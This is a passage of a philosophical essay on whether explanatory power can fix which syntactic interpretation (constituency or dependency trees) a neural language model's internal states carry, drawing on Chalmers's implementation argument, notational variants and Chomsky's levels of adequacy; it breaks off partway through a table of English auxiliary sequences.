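# Can explanatory power settle which linguistic interpretation a neural network's internal states have?

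## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. After "So long and thanks for", for example, a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To calculate these probabilities, the model computes a long list of numbers for every word in the text. Researchers often describe these lists in grammatical terms, reporting, for instance, that part of a list encodes the subject of the sentence or how its clauses nest.

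The numbers that make up a network's internal states have no grammatical labels, so a researcher has to supply a rule that translates them into grammar. Several rules may fit the same numbers. Linguists have a similar problem, since more than one grammar can account for the same sentences, and many of them prefer the grammar that explains more. Whether researchers could use the same standard to find the right translation for a network depends a good deal on what they mean by "explains" and "right".

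### Inside a language model

Large language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text so that the model's predictions improve. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. The units of text are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we will treat "dogs", "chase" and "cats" as one token each.

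The standard design is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers ($d$ was 512 in the original transformer of 2017), and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. A stack might hold anywhere from 12 to 96 blocks or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft on the architecture. Each block produces one new vector per token, of the same length as before. The vectors affect one another through a step called attention, which in simplified form computes, for the token at position $i$,

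$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ grows with the similarity between $x_i$ and $x_j$. An internal state is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and word position for a given input.

The sum covers only the current position and earlier ones, so a left-to-right model has the same state at "dogs" whether the sentence continues with "chase cats" or "sleep". Anything the network computes about "dogs" being the subject of "chase" must appear at "chase" or later.

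### Categories, trees and grammars

Linguists sort words and phrases into categories, such as noun, verb and noun phrase, largely by where they can occur. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit. Jurafsky and Martin support the idea with phrases like "three parties from Brooklyn" and "the Broadway coppers". Either phrase can stand before a verb, as "they" can, but most of the words inside them can't on their own ("from arrive" is not English).

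A constituency tree shows how the constituents nest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) describes such a tree as a set of points, or nodes, one for each syntactic unit. A line leading up from a node means "is an immediate subpart of". Brackets give the same information in less space. In [dogs [chase cats]], "chase" and "cats" form a unit, which combines with "dogs".

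A grammar, in the sense that matters here, is a finite set of rules that yields the sentences of a language together with their structures. Generative grammar, the tradition associated with Noam Chomsky, treats a speaker's knowledge of language as an explicit system of this kind. Three rules are enough for the example:

- S → NP VP (a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase)
- VP → Verb NP
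- NP → Noun

With a short word list, these rules produce "dogs chase cats" and the bracketing above. Replacing the first two rules with S → X NP and X → NP Verb produces the same strings with a different bracketing, [[dogs chase] cats]. Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they produce the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also assign the same structures, apart from the names of the categories. A list of acceptable sentences, however long, cannot distinguish between weakly equivalent grammars.

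A dependency tree links words directly, without grouping them into phrases. Jurafsky and Martin define it as a set of labeled arrows, each running from a head, the organizing word, to one of its dependents. One word, the root, has no head, and every other word has exactly one. In "dogs chase cats", the root is "chase", "dogs" is its subject, and "cats" is its object.

### One sentence, several interpretations

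An interpretation function is a function that assigns linguistic descriptions (categories, relations, trees) to internal states. It has to be a general rule, applicable to new sentences as well as to the one at hand. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a tiny network has states only two numbers long:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| chase | 0.8 | 0.3 |
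| cats | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Function D takes the word with the largest first number as the root, and attaches the noun to the left of the root as subject and the noun to the right as object. This gives the dependency tree headed by "chase".

Function C joins the two neighboring words whose second numbers are closest, then joins that pair to the remaining word. The gap is 0.6 between "dogs" and "chase" and 0.1 between "chase" and "cats", so C returns [dogs [chase cats]].

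If we apply C's recipe to the first numbers instead, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.7, so "dogs" and "chase" join first and the output is [[dogs chase] cats]. We call this function C*.

C and C* contradict each other about which words form a unit. They are rival interpretations, meaning interpretation functions that fit the same states but imply incompatible claims about them. It is harder to tell whether D and C are rivals. D's tree has no node for "chase cats", but it may still be compatible with there being such a unit. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the most widely used English dependency treebanks (collections of sentences with their trees) were converted automatically from constituency treebanks. Perhaps D and C are only notational variants, two ways of writing the same claims. They become rivals once somebody adds a claim about the network, for example that it computes something for "chase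 cats" as a whole before it incorporates "dogs".

D also takes some of its structure from the sentence rather than the vectors, because its rule "noun on the left is the subject" uses word order. One can ask of any interpretation how much of a tree comes from the states and how much comes from the function applied to them.

### What could make a structure the network's own

Philosophers have asked a similar question about mental representation for decades. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, draw two conditions from that literature. A state represents a feature only if it reliably carries information about the feature and the system goes on to use that information. To test the first condition, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property from the states. To test the second, they alter the states and check how the model's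 output changes. For example, if erasing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural makes the model choose the wrong verb form, the model was using that information.

Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, which neither condition guarantees. On many theories, a state can misrepresent because some history of selection, in this case training, gave it the function of tracking one thing rather than another. They also warn that a match between the relations among states and the relations in some domain counts for very little unless the system's success depends on it, since such matches are trivial to find. In the toy network, for example, six numbers yielded three structures.

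These conditions rule out many interpretations, but it is less clear that they distinguish between trees. Both D and C make "dogs" the subject, so both predict a plural verb, and the experiment that erases number information supports them equally. A test that separates them would have to find an effect that depends on "chase cats" being a unit.

The same gap exists for human speakers. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) observes that one language may have both a compositional model, which builds the meaning of a whole from its parts, and a non-compositional one. So the existence of a compositional model for a language doesn't show that a given speaker uses that model internally. In the introduction to his book *Psychosyntax*, David Pereplyotchik argues that even a grammar that fits into the simplest and most unified theory of all human languages needs a great deal of further support from psycholinguistics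 before anyone can assign it a role in the mind. If he is right, the best grammar of English may not describe what goes on in an English speaker, and there is even less reason to assume that it describes what goes on in a network.

### Three readings of "fix"

Suppose somebody says that explanatory power fixes the interpretation of a network's states. They might mean any of three things.

They might mean that explanatory power is evidence. On this reading, there is already a fact about which structure the network has, and explaining a lot makes an interpretation more likely to match it. A doctor who infers an infection from a pattern of symptoms reasons like this, since the infection was there before the inference. The evidential reading requires an account of what the fact consists in, and Millière and Buckner's conditions are a candidate. It also requires a reason to think better explanations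 are more often true. That is fairly plausible when "better" means covering more cases, and less so when it means more elegant.

A bolder claim is that explanatory power makes an interpretation correct. On this constitutive reading, the network's structure is simply whichever one best explains what the network does. The corresponding view about minds is interpretationism. Millière and Buckner discuss a version, applied to language models by Lederman and Mahowald, on which a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it gives the most tractable explanation of its behavior. Their topic is reference, but the same reasoning applies to syntax, and so does the worry about who must find the explanation tractable. Unless the standard of a good explanation is independent of the people giving it, two laboratories with different tastes could make two different syntax trees correct.

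The claim might instead be purely practical, that explanatory power justifies only the use of an interpretation. A researcher can describe a network in terms of subjects and clauses because this helps to find errors or design experiments, without holding that the network contains them. This is close to the fictionalism that Millière and Buckner describe in the debate about beliefs, where treating a model as a believer may be a useful pretense. The practical reading is the easiest to defend, but it gives up on finding the network's own structure, which is what many people wanted from an interpretation.

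The readings differ on what follows if two rivals, C and C*, explain everything equally well. On the evidential reading, one of them may still be correct, and researchers have failed to find out which. On the constitutive reading, if the tie would survive all possible evidence, nothing could make one correct rather than the other. On the practical reading, the tie is not a problem, because one can use whichever is more convenient.

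Two terms distinguish these outcomes. Underdetermination means that the available evidence is not enough to decide between rival theories, so a new experiment can end it. Indeterminacy is stronger, because it means that no fact, known or unknown, makes one rival correct, and so no experiment could discover which one is. Underdetermination is common in science and doesn't by itself imply indeterminacy, for which philosophers have offered separate arguments.

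### Predicting, intervening and explaining

"Explanatory power" needs some care as well, because people often use it for predictive success, and predictive success comes in at least two kinds.

An interpretation can help predict a model's outputs. If "keys" is the subject of "The keys to the cabinet", a model that tracks subjects should prefer "are" to "is" as the next word. But one can predict this without looking at the model's internal states, and any syntax tree that makes "keys" the subject gives the same prediction. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, distinguishes behavioral studies, which look only at how models respond to inputs, from studies that decode internal states and studies that manipulate them.

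Manipulating the internal states allows a more demanding kind of prediction, about what will happen if they change. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes how researchers record some of a model's activations on one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. In the toy network, if we raise the first number at "dogs" from 0.2 to 0.9, D makes "dogs" the root, while C returns the same tree as before. Given an assumption about how later layers use the tree, the two interpretations then predict different effects on the output, even if they agree about every unedited sentence.

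An interpretation that gets all such predictions right is not necessarily an explanation. An exact copy of the network would predict every output and the effect of every edit, but it would be just as hard to understand as the original. An explanation has to leave things out and still stay accurate. Millière and Buckner suggest that even an approximate match between a network and a simple algorithm can have explanatory value when it supports predictions about new inputs and new interventions. Prediction is therefore a large part of explanation, though I don't think anyone has shown that it is all of it.

 

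Linguists disagree about what the rest consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three tendencies. Externalists value accurate models of attested language that extend to unseen cases, emergentists look for cognitive, cultural or historical causes, and essentialists, including Chomsky's followers, want abstract principles that hold across languages. Linguists from different camps could rank C and D differently from the same data. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) criticizes recent generative work for often invoking "(genuine) explanation" without measurable criteria, and proposes comparing the simplicity and efficiency of fully developed theories.

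Some explanations address why a network has structure of some kind, not which structure it has. Futrell (2026) points to edge detection in vision, where neural networks helped to show that edge detectors arise from the function of vision, the statistics of visual input and general principles of efficient processing. A similar account might show why predicting the next word favors states that track grammatical structure. That account could be entirely correct and still leave C and D tied.

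### Meaning and human likeness

Whether a language model understands what it produces is a separate question. Skeptics argue that a system that learns only from text never connects the word "dogs" to dogs, and others reply that its words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text. Neither argument depends on which syntactic tree we attribute to the network. Millière and Buckner call tracking the syntactic roles of words a "purely intra-linguistic function", and a network could group "chase" with "cats" whether or not it understands either word.

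The question also doesn't depend on whether models resemble human speakers. Even if a network built constituents where people build dependencies, or the reverse, there would still be something to find out about how the network handles language. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) hold that models can inform linguistics, without replacing linguistic theory, as working examples of how a system might handle language. But to use a model as an example, we need some idea of how it does handle language, and that requires an interpretation of its states.

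## Three ways in which many interpretations can fit the same states

It is easy to find two interpretations of a network's states that fit equally well. What this implies depends on why both fit. Someone may have built one of the mappings so that it could not fail to fit. The two interpretations may be the same claim in different notations. Or they may conflict, while the evidence so far supports both. We need to choose between explanations only in the third case, so it helps to rule out the other two first.

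### Mappings that cannot fail

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. The philosopher David Chalmers goes through the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), using Putnam's example of a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.

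A rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep disturbing it. (Chalmers suspects there are exceptions but grants the point.) We can therefore divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages and call the rock's states during them s1 to s7. We then define "a" as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and "b" as "s2 or s4 or s6". From minute to minute the rock alternates between a and b, just as the machine alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other machine of this type, and the last column of the table applies it to one that cycles through X, Y and Z.

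| Minute starting at | Condition of the rock | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | X |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Y |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | Z |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | X |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Y |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | Z |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | X |

John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), and repeated it in 1992. He argued that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the textbook definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program. Searle thought that a better definition, one that required causal relations between a program's states, could probably block this result. He was more bothered that nothing in the physics of an object makes one of its states a 0 or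 a 1. In his view, somebody has to assign it that role.

Both philosophers were writing about minds, but their argument also applies to grammar. Suppose a network reads a thousand sentences and is never in exactly the same state twice. We could pair each state with a syntax tree chosen at random. This pairing is a function from states to trees, and it fits every state we have recorded.

Most people feel that this is cheating, though it is harder to say why. Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out a state like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", so he doesn't rely on the objection that such states are unnatural. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, an online essay, comes closer to explaining the problem by replacing the rock with the whole numbers. If we pair step 1 of a computation with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2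 and so on, the numbers "implement" the computation in Putnam's sense. But the pairing only lists the steps, and someone must already have run the computation to write that list.

### What a mapping has to get right

Chalmers's own objection is that the mapping must also hold in circumstances other than the actual ones. For every transition P → Q in the machine's rules, he requires that being in a state mapped to P would cause the physical system to enter a state mapped to Q, even if that transition never came up.

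Putnam's rock fails on both counts because his mapping matches only one run of the machine. If a truck had gone by at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition outside s1 to s7, which the mapping assigns to no machine state. And if the machine has a third state, C, that it didn't enter in those seven minutes, no condition of the rock corresponds to it.

Chalmers then shows, somewhat against his own position, that this requirement is still too weak. If the rock has a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it, one can construct a mapping that satisfies the requirement for every machine of this kind. The clock gives the rock an endless series of new physical states, and each dial setting gives it another series, which can be mapped to machine states that the actual run left out. He concludes that machines without inputs are too easy to imitate, because they only follow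 a fixed path.

If a machine takes inputs, its next state depends on both its input and its current state, and the mapping must also hold for inputs the machine never received. A clock and dial no longer suffice, because the clock ticks the same way whatever its input. But suppose one device prints 0 in response to every number and records the numbers it has received, while another machine tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. The first device is in a different state after every possible series of inputs, so we can map each of those states to whatever the prime tester would be doing after the same inputs. With a dial added, the device meets the requirement for all possible inputs, though it never tests any number. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it, at least for machines whose states have no internal structure.

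This is the case that matters for language models, because they also have a record of their inputs. The vectors that enter the first block correspond one to one with the tokens of the text, so anyone with the model's vocabulary can read the sentence off them. A function W could do this and then pass the sentence to a parser, an ordinary program that assigns trees to sentences. W would work for new sentences too. Because the parser supplies all of the grammar, W would return [dogs [chase cats]] with one parser, in agreement with function C from the toy network. With another parser it would return [[dogs chase] cats], or a tree from a grammar that no linguist has defended.

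To deal with such cases, Chalmers adds a requirement about parts. He describes a computation by a list of components, $[S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n]$, each with its own value, and by rules for how the next value of each component depends on the current values of all of them. A system runs such a computation only if every component corresponds to a separate region of the system, and only if the rules still hold when the regions are in combinations that never occurred. W doesn't identify any part of the network with the unit "chase cats". If we choose a part ourselves, we have to predict what will happen when that part changes and the rest stays the same. The fact that the words are recoverable gives us no reason to expect that prediction to come true.

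One could still cheat by building a system in which every component keeps a record of all the others, but it would have to grow very fast. With three components, it would triple in size at each step and, by Chalmers's calculation, reach about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size after 100 steps.

He leaves two problems open. The first is that the giant system, though physically infeasible, is logically possible and would still pass his test. He would like to rule it out, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he has no precise version of the rule. The second is that requiring separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value to wherever there is free space, and the program still runs.

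The requirement of separate regions is very hard for neural networks to meet, because a feature is often spread over many numbers that it shares with other features. Researchers therefore want to count something as a part even if it has no region to itself. But if a part can be any function of the whole state, the requirement no longer constrains the mapping. Chalmers shows that one can then start from a mapping of the undivided state and define as many "components" as one likes. A theorem that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, discussed below with the intervention experiments, relies on the same freedom to define parts.

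Not everyone accepts that events that never happen should count. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite stretch of time every open system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton on a given run. This may cause trouble in a debate about consciousness, since it is at least odd that events that never happen should affect what somebody experiences. It causes little trouble for grammar, because an interpretation of a language model has to apply to sentences the model hasn't read yet, and a record of one run doesn't.

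Searle's deeper worry would still remain, because he would say that an observer supplies even the best-behaved mapping. Chalmers agrees that an observer chooses which description to try on a system, but he points out that the observer doesn't choose whether it fits. This seems right for syntax as well. Somebody has to decide to ask about constituents, but the network determines how its output changes when we alter a state.

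A researcher who rules out every contrived mapping may still be left with two interpretations. Chalmers thinks one system commonly runs several computations at once, and the philosopher Oron Shagrir treats such cases as a separate problem for computational theories of mind.

### The same claim in two notations

Two interpretations that both pass may mean the same thing. This happens often enough with grammars that linguists have terms for it.

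Part of that vocabulary is the distinction between weak equivalence (the same sentences) and strong equivalence (the same structures too). Here are two small grammars for lists of animals, in which a conjunction (Conj) is either "and" or "or":

| Grammar R | Grammar L |
|---|---|
| NP → Noun Conj NP | NP → NP Conj Noun |
| NP → Noun | NP → Noun |

Both grammars generate "dogs", "dogs and cats", "dogs and cats or mice", and every other string made of a noun followed by any number of conjunction-noun pairs. They generate the same strings, so they are weakly equivalent. But R brackets the longest example as [dogs and [cats or mice]], and L brackets it as [[dogs and cats] or mice], so they are not strongly equivalent.

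The brackets affect meaning. If Ann keeps only mice, then "Ann keeps dogs and cats or mice" is false on R's bracketing and true on L's. English speakers can take the sentence either way, so neither grammar is adequate by itself. Replacing "NP" with "K" throughout R, by contrast, changes only a name.

Kent Johnson's *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics* (2015) counts two theories as notational variants if and only if they have all the same empirical consequences, including those nobody has worked out yet. Whether weakly equivalent grammars are notational variants therefore depends on what the grammars are supposed to account for. If a grammar of English only has to account for strings, R and L are variants, but they aren't if it has to account for what sentences can mean. On this definition, people can also be wrong about which theories are variants. In one of the earliest uses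 of the term, Noam Chomsky warned that linguists could easily take two theories to be in competition when each translates into the other.

Linguists usually bring up notational variants as a complaint, meaning that somebody's new theory is an old one in disguise. Johnson thinks they are useful, and his reason comes from measurement. Suppose $f$ is a temperature scale on which larger differences between numbers stand for larger differences in temperature. Then every scale of the form

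$$g = \alpha f + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

does the job equally well. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, $\alpha$ is 1.8 and $\beta$ is 32.

Three pans of water at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so calling the second pan "twice as hot" on this basis reports a fact about the Celsius scale. On both scales, however, the difference between the second and third pans is twice the difference between the first and second (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit), so this ratio of differences is a fact about the water.

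Johnson proposes to treat grammars in the same way. Under his Invariance Principle, the empirical content of a grammar is whatever all of its notational variants share. The grouping of words in a linguist's tree is a claim about English, because it stays the same when the tree is rewritten as a row of brackets. The lengths and angles of the tree's lines are not claims about English, and neither is the choice of a tree over brackets. Johnson also uses this principle to answer W. V. Quine, who took the existence of equivalent grammars to show that none of them is the correct one. Johnson accepts that there are infinitely many, but replies that we may still learn a lot about the speaker from what they have in common.

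New evidence can expand what counts as content. If we learn where the true zero of temperature is, only scales of the form $g = \alpha f$ remain acceptable, and "twice as hot" becomes meaningful. Similarly, evidence about what sentences mean turns the difference between R and L from a matter of style into a disagreement.

The comparison applies quite directly to networks. In the toy network, the second numbers at "dogs", "chase" and "cats" were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. If we triple all of them and divide by three the weights that later layers apply to them, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. The gaps between neighboring words are now 1.8 and 0.3, so C still groups "chase" with "cats". But a rule that classifies a word as a noun if its second number is larger than its first no longer works. It used to classify all three words correctly, but "chase" now has 0.8 and 0.9, so the rule classifies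 it as a noun. We could repair the rule by dividing the second number by three before comparing, much as we convert a thermometer reading. But we can't treat "the second number is larger than the first" as a discovery about how the network stores nouns.

Johnson admits that linguistics has no theorem specifying exactly which grammars are variants of one another, as there is for temperature scales. This is partly because linguists are still discovering the facts that a grammar must account for. He concedes that the variants of a grammar could turn out to be so diverse that they share almost nothing interesting, which would make Quine's objection devastating. Johnson sees little evidence of this, and thinks one has to check case by case.

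Johnson starts with Merge, the operation in Chomsky's more recent theories that combines two items and labels the result with one of them. Linguists usually write Merge as forming a set, so the order of the items doesn't matter. Johnson rewrites it as an operation on an ordered pair in which the first item always provides the label. As far as he knows, nobody has defended the orderless version with evidence. Until somebody does, the lack of order may be just a convention of the notation, like the zero point on the Celsius scale, rather than a claim about language.

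### Dependency and constituency

It is harder to say whether dependency trees and constituency trees are notational variants, and the answer matters for functions C and D from the toy network. *Dependency Grammar v. Constituency Grammar*, a piece on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that most people in the field regard the two systems as variants that differ in convenience. Yet, as Kahane and Mazziotta note in *Syntactic Polygraphs* (2015), constituency trees record layers of wholes and parts, while dependency trees record governors, or heads. De Marneffe and Nivre, in *Dependency Grammar* (2019), describe the dependency approach as a theoretical tradition as well as a descriptive one, which would be odd if it were only a way of drawing trees.

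Converting a constituency tree into a dependency tree requires knowing the head of each phrase. Suppose that in [dogs [chase cats]], "chase" is the head of both "chase cats" and the whole sentence. Linking each remaining word to the head it combines with gives the tree that D produced, in which "dogs" and "cats" both depend on "chase".

However, [[dogs chase] cats] gives the same result if "chase" is the head throughout, and so does a flat [dogs chase cats] with no inner group. The conversion preserves which word depends on which, but not which noun joined the verb first. So C and C*, which contradict each other, both convert into the output of D.

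Brackets without information about heads also fail to determine a single dependency tree. In [dogs [chase cats]], either word could be the head of the inner group, and either that word or "dogs" could be the head of the whole, which allows four dependency trees. In one of them, "chase" depends on "cats", which depends on "dogs". No linguist would want that tree, but the brackets don't exclude it.

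The same thing happens with whole grammars. The entry on dependency grammar in nLab, an online reference work for mathematics, explains how to translate dependency rules into rewriting rules of the kind used above. A dependency rule that allows a verb one noun on its left and one on its right becomes "Verb → Noun chase Noun", with a similar rule for every other verb of that type. Each resulting rule has exactly one actual word on its right-hand side. The rule "VP → Verb NP" has none, so it has no direct counterpart in a dependency grammar. Translating rewriting rules into dependency rules therefore gives only weak equivalence, which preserves the sentences but not their structures.

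This helps explain why linguists disagree. Someone whose theory of phrases already specifies the head of every phrase can produce a dependency tree whenever one is needed, and may well feel that dependency grammar adds nothing. But nobody can recover the extra layer of grouping from a bare dependency tree, so the substantive question is whether that layer helps explain anything.

Nefdt and Baggio (2023), in *Notational variants and cognition*, argue that the two systems can be compared by which structures people represent and track when they use language, as well as by formal equivalence. They review arguments and evidence from linguistics, psycholinguistics and neurolinguistics for the cognitive or neural reality of dependency grammar. They then raise the possibility that people can track both kinds of structure, either alternately or in parallel, and that knowing the syntax of a language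 consists in having both abilities.

It may seem strange that a measurement of the brain could separate two trees when software can derive both from a single analysis. Lopopolo, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing Syntactic Operations in the Brain*, did it by looking at when the work happens. For each word in a sentence they counted how many dependency links connect it to earlier words, and how many phrases it completes. These are the counts for their example sentence:

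| | The | man | saw | a | brown | dog | in | the | park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to earlier words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Phrases completed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(The paper's table has one link for "park", but its text lists two, to "in" and to "the".) Both rows add up to eight, but dependency links accumulate steadily, whereas most of the phrases close at the last word. If a brain region builds phrases, its activity should follow the second row.

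The researchers reanalyzed brain scans of 24 native Dutch speakers who had listened to excerpts from three novels, about 3,000 words in all. They controlled for how common each word was and how unexpected it was given the previous two. In the left superior temporal gyrus, a strip along the side of the brain, the phrase count improved the prediction of activity a great deal (a chi-squared value of 41.8), but the dependency count didn't (1.1). In part of the left temporal pole, further forward, the dependency count improved the prediction (12.8) and the phrase count didn't (0.8). The dependency count also did better in a region of the frontal lobe, but that result didn't hold up after correction for the number of tests.

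This fits Nefdt and Baggio's suggestion that both structures are present. But I wouldn't put too much weight on it, because the counts depend on several assumptions about listeners as well as on the trees. Lopopolo and colleagues assume that all links take equal effort, that all phrases do too, and that listeners do the work for a phrase when it ends. If listeners did it at the start instead, the same constituency trees would give a different second row.

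Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, makes a stronger case for dependencies alone. He holds that dependency grammar is a simple way to represent how words combine, and that many effects in reading behavior and brain activity result from the effort of connecting words that are far apart. In "The dogs that the farmer fed chase cats", four words separate "dogs" from "chase", so the theory predicts that connecting them will take more effort than in "The dogs chase cats". This favors dependencies only if constituency theories can't predict the same difference. A constituency theory that specifies heads probably can, by measuring the distance between the heads of the phrases it combines.

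If people do track both structures, dependency and constituency analyses differ in content but don't conflict. "Speakers group the verb with its object" and "speakers link the verb to its subject" can both be true. The analyses conflict once someone adds that speakers do only one of these things, or that one structure is a by-product of the other.

### Sorting a pair of interpretations

Given two interpretations of the same states, we should first check whether each depends on the network at all. We can do this quickly by replacing the states with a plain list of the words. W still produces the same trees, so the trees were never evidence about the network. C produces nothing, because it needs the second numbers. D relies partly on word order, so it falls in between. If an interpretation passes this test, we should then try it on new sentences and edit whichever part of the state it identifies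 with a piece of structure. If the edits don't have the effects it implies, we can drop it without asking whether it is simpler or more elegant than its competitor.

If neither interpretation has been ruled out, we can try to translate between them. The translation has to work in both directions without consulting the states again. Brackets and tree diagrams can easily be translated this way. If a conversion works in only one direction, like the one from constituency trees with heads to dependency trees, then one interpretation contains more information than the other. Translating the trees successfully is not quite enough to show that the interpretations are equivalent, because they might still attach the same tree to different parts of the network, and so predict different effects when we edit one of those parts.

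When translation fails, we look for something that one interpretation implies and the other excludes. For C and C*, suppose we raise the second number at "cats" from 0.4 to 1.0. The gap between "chase" and "cats" becomes 0.7, which is larger than the 0.6 between "dogs" and "chase", so the grouping changes according to C. It stays the same according to C*, which uses only the first numbers. The edit should therefore affect whatever the network does with the grouping if C is right, but not if C* is right.

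| Pair | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| C and W | W is contrived | W gives the same trees for a list of words |
| C written in brackets and C drawn as trees | Notational variants | Each converts to the other without loss |
| C and C* | Rivals | They imply different groupings, and an edit can separate them |
| C and D | Different but compatible | They become rivals if someone claims that the network has only one of the structures |

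A verdict that two interpretations are rivals is more secure than a verdict that they are notational variants, because one good experiment is enough to show that they are rivals. To show that they are notational variants, we have to establish that no experiment could distinguish them. Without something like the theorem for temperature scales, the only support for that claim is usually that nobody has thought of such an experiment.

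## How generative grammarians choose between grammars that fit

In the toy network, we could change a number and see whether the grouping of the words changed, but linguists can't do this to a speaker. Generative grammarians have mostly chosen between rival grammars by asking which sentences speakers accept and how they interpret them. To learn more from this evidence, they combined it with a theory of how children learn languages. In their writing, "explanation" often refers to that theory.

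### Three levels of adequacy

Chomsky held that an account of a language can succeed at three levels, which *Levels of adequacy* lists as observational, descriptive and explanatory. A grammar is observationally adequate if it separates the strings of words that are sentences from those that aren't. It is descriptively adequate if it also captures the knowledge behind a speaker's intuitions, including how words group together. Explanatory adequacy requires an account of how speakers acquire that knowledge.

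The two grammars for "dogs chase cats" produce the same strings, so they do equally well at the observational level. They conflict at the descriptive level, and linguists have argued about which kind of grouping is right. In the 1960s, E. M. Uhlenbeck proposed dividing "the man saw the boy" into [the man saw] [the boy], the same kind of grouping as [[dogs chase] cats]. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, replied that Uhlenbeck would presumably also have to divide "the man put it into the box" into [the man put] [it into the box]. Chomsky knew of no evidence for such units.

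Chomsky also described what would count as evidence for a unit. A grammatical rule might need to mention the unit, or the unit might have its own meaning. Speakers might pronounce it with a characteristic contour, or listeners might perceive it as a group. He found no such evidence for "old and middle-aged" in "young, old, and middle-aged voters", so he concluded that the three adjectives form a list with no inner grouping.

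Sometimes the relevant intuition takes work to find. "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" differ in structure, though they look parallel, and the difference shows up when the embedded clause is made passive. "I expected a specialist to examine John" is true exactly when "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" is true. But "I persuaded a specialist to examine John" means that I talked to the specialist, while "I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist" means that I talked to John. Chomsky's explanation is that "persuade" takes both a person and a clause as its objects, while "expect" takes only a clause. He said that no English grammar he could find had pointed out the difference, and that his own earlier work had missed it too.

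Explanatory adequacy is a standard for a general theory of grammar, of which the grammar of English would be one instance. A theory meets the standard if it selects the grammar a child ends up with, given the sentences the child hears. This is hard because many grammars fit what any child hears. In 1965, Chomsky thought linguists could meet the standard only in very restricted areas.

### The evaluation measure

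Chomsky treated the child as a device that takes in a sample of a language and produces a grammar. The device needs a way to represent sentences and their structures, limits on which grammars are possible, and a method for working out which structure each possible grammar gives each sentence. If several grammars still fit the sample, it also needs a way to choose among them.

The last component is the evaluation measure, a function $m$ that assigns a number to every possible grammar, with lower numbers for better ones. If $\mathcal{G}(D)$ is the set of possible grammars compatible with the data $D$, the child ends up with

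$$G^* = \underset{G \in \mathcal{G}(D)}{\arg\min}\; m(G)$$

which is the compatible grammar with the lowest number.

Chomsky meant $m$ as a hypothesis about children, not as a measure of the linguist's taste. Two measures may pick different grammars from the same data, and those grammars may make different predictions about sentences the child has never heard. We can discover that a proposed measure is wrong by checking how speakers treat such sentences. Chomsky compared finding the right measure to determining a physical constant. We observe which grammars people acquire from which data and look for the function that connects the two.

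Chomsky expected most of the progress to come from narrowing the set of possible grammars, leaving fewer for the measure to rank. In principle, the set could be so narrow and the data so rich that only one grammar fit, and no measure would be needed. But the set can't be narrowed too far, because it has to include a good grammar for every human language. *Levels of adequacy* attributes important later developments in his theories to this tension between describing languages and explaining how children learn them.

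### Four symbols or twenty

Chomsky's best-known illustration is the English auxiliary, the part of a sentence that contains tense and words like "might" and "have". It always includes a tense. It may also include a modal (such as "may" or "can"), the perfect ("have" with a form like "chased") and the progressive ("be" with a form like "chasing"), in that order. This allows eight sequences:

| Sequence | Example |
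|---|---|
| Tense | The dogs chased cats |
| Tense, Modal | The dogs might chase cats |
| Tense, Perfect | The dogs had chased cats |
| Tense, Progressive | The dogs were chasing cats |
| Tense, Modal, Perfect | The dogs might have chased cats |
| Tense, Modal, Progressive | The dogs might be chasing cats |
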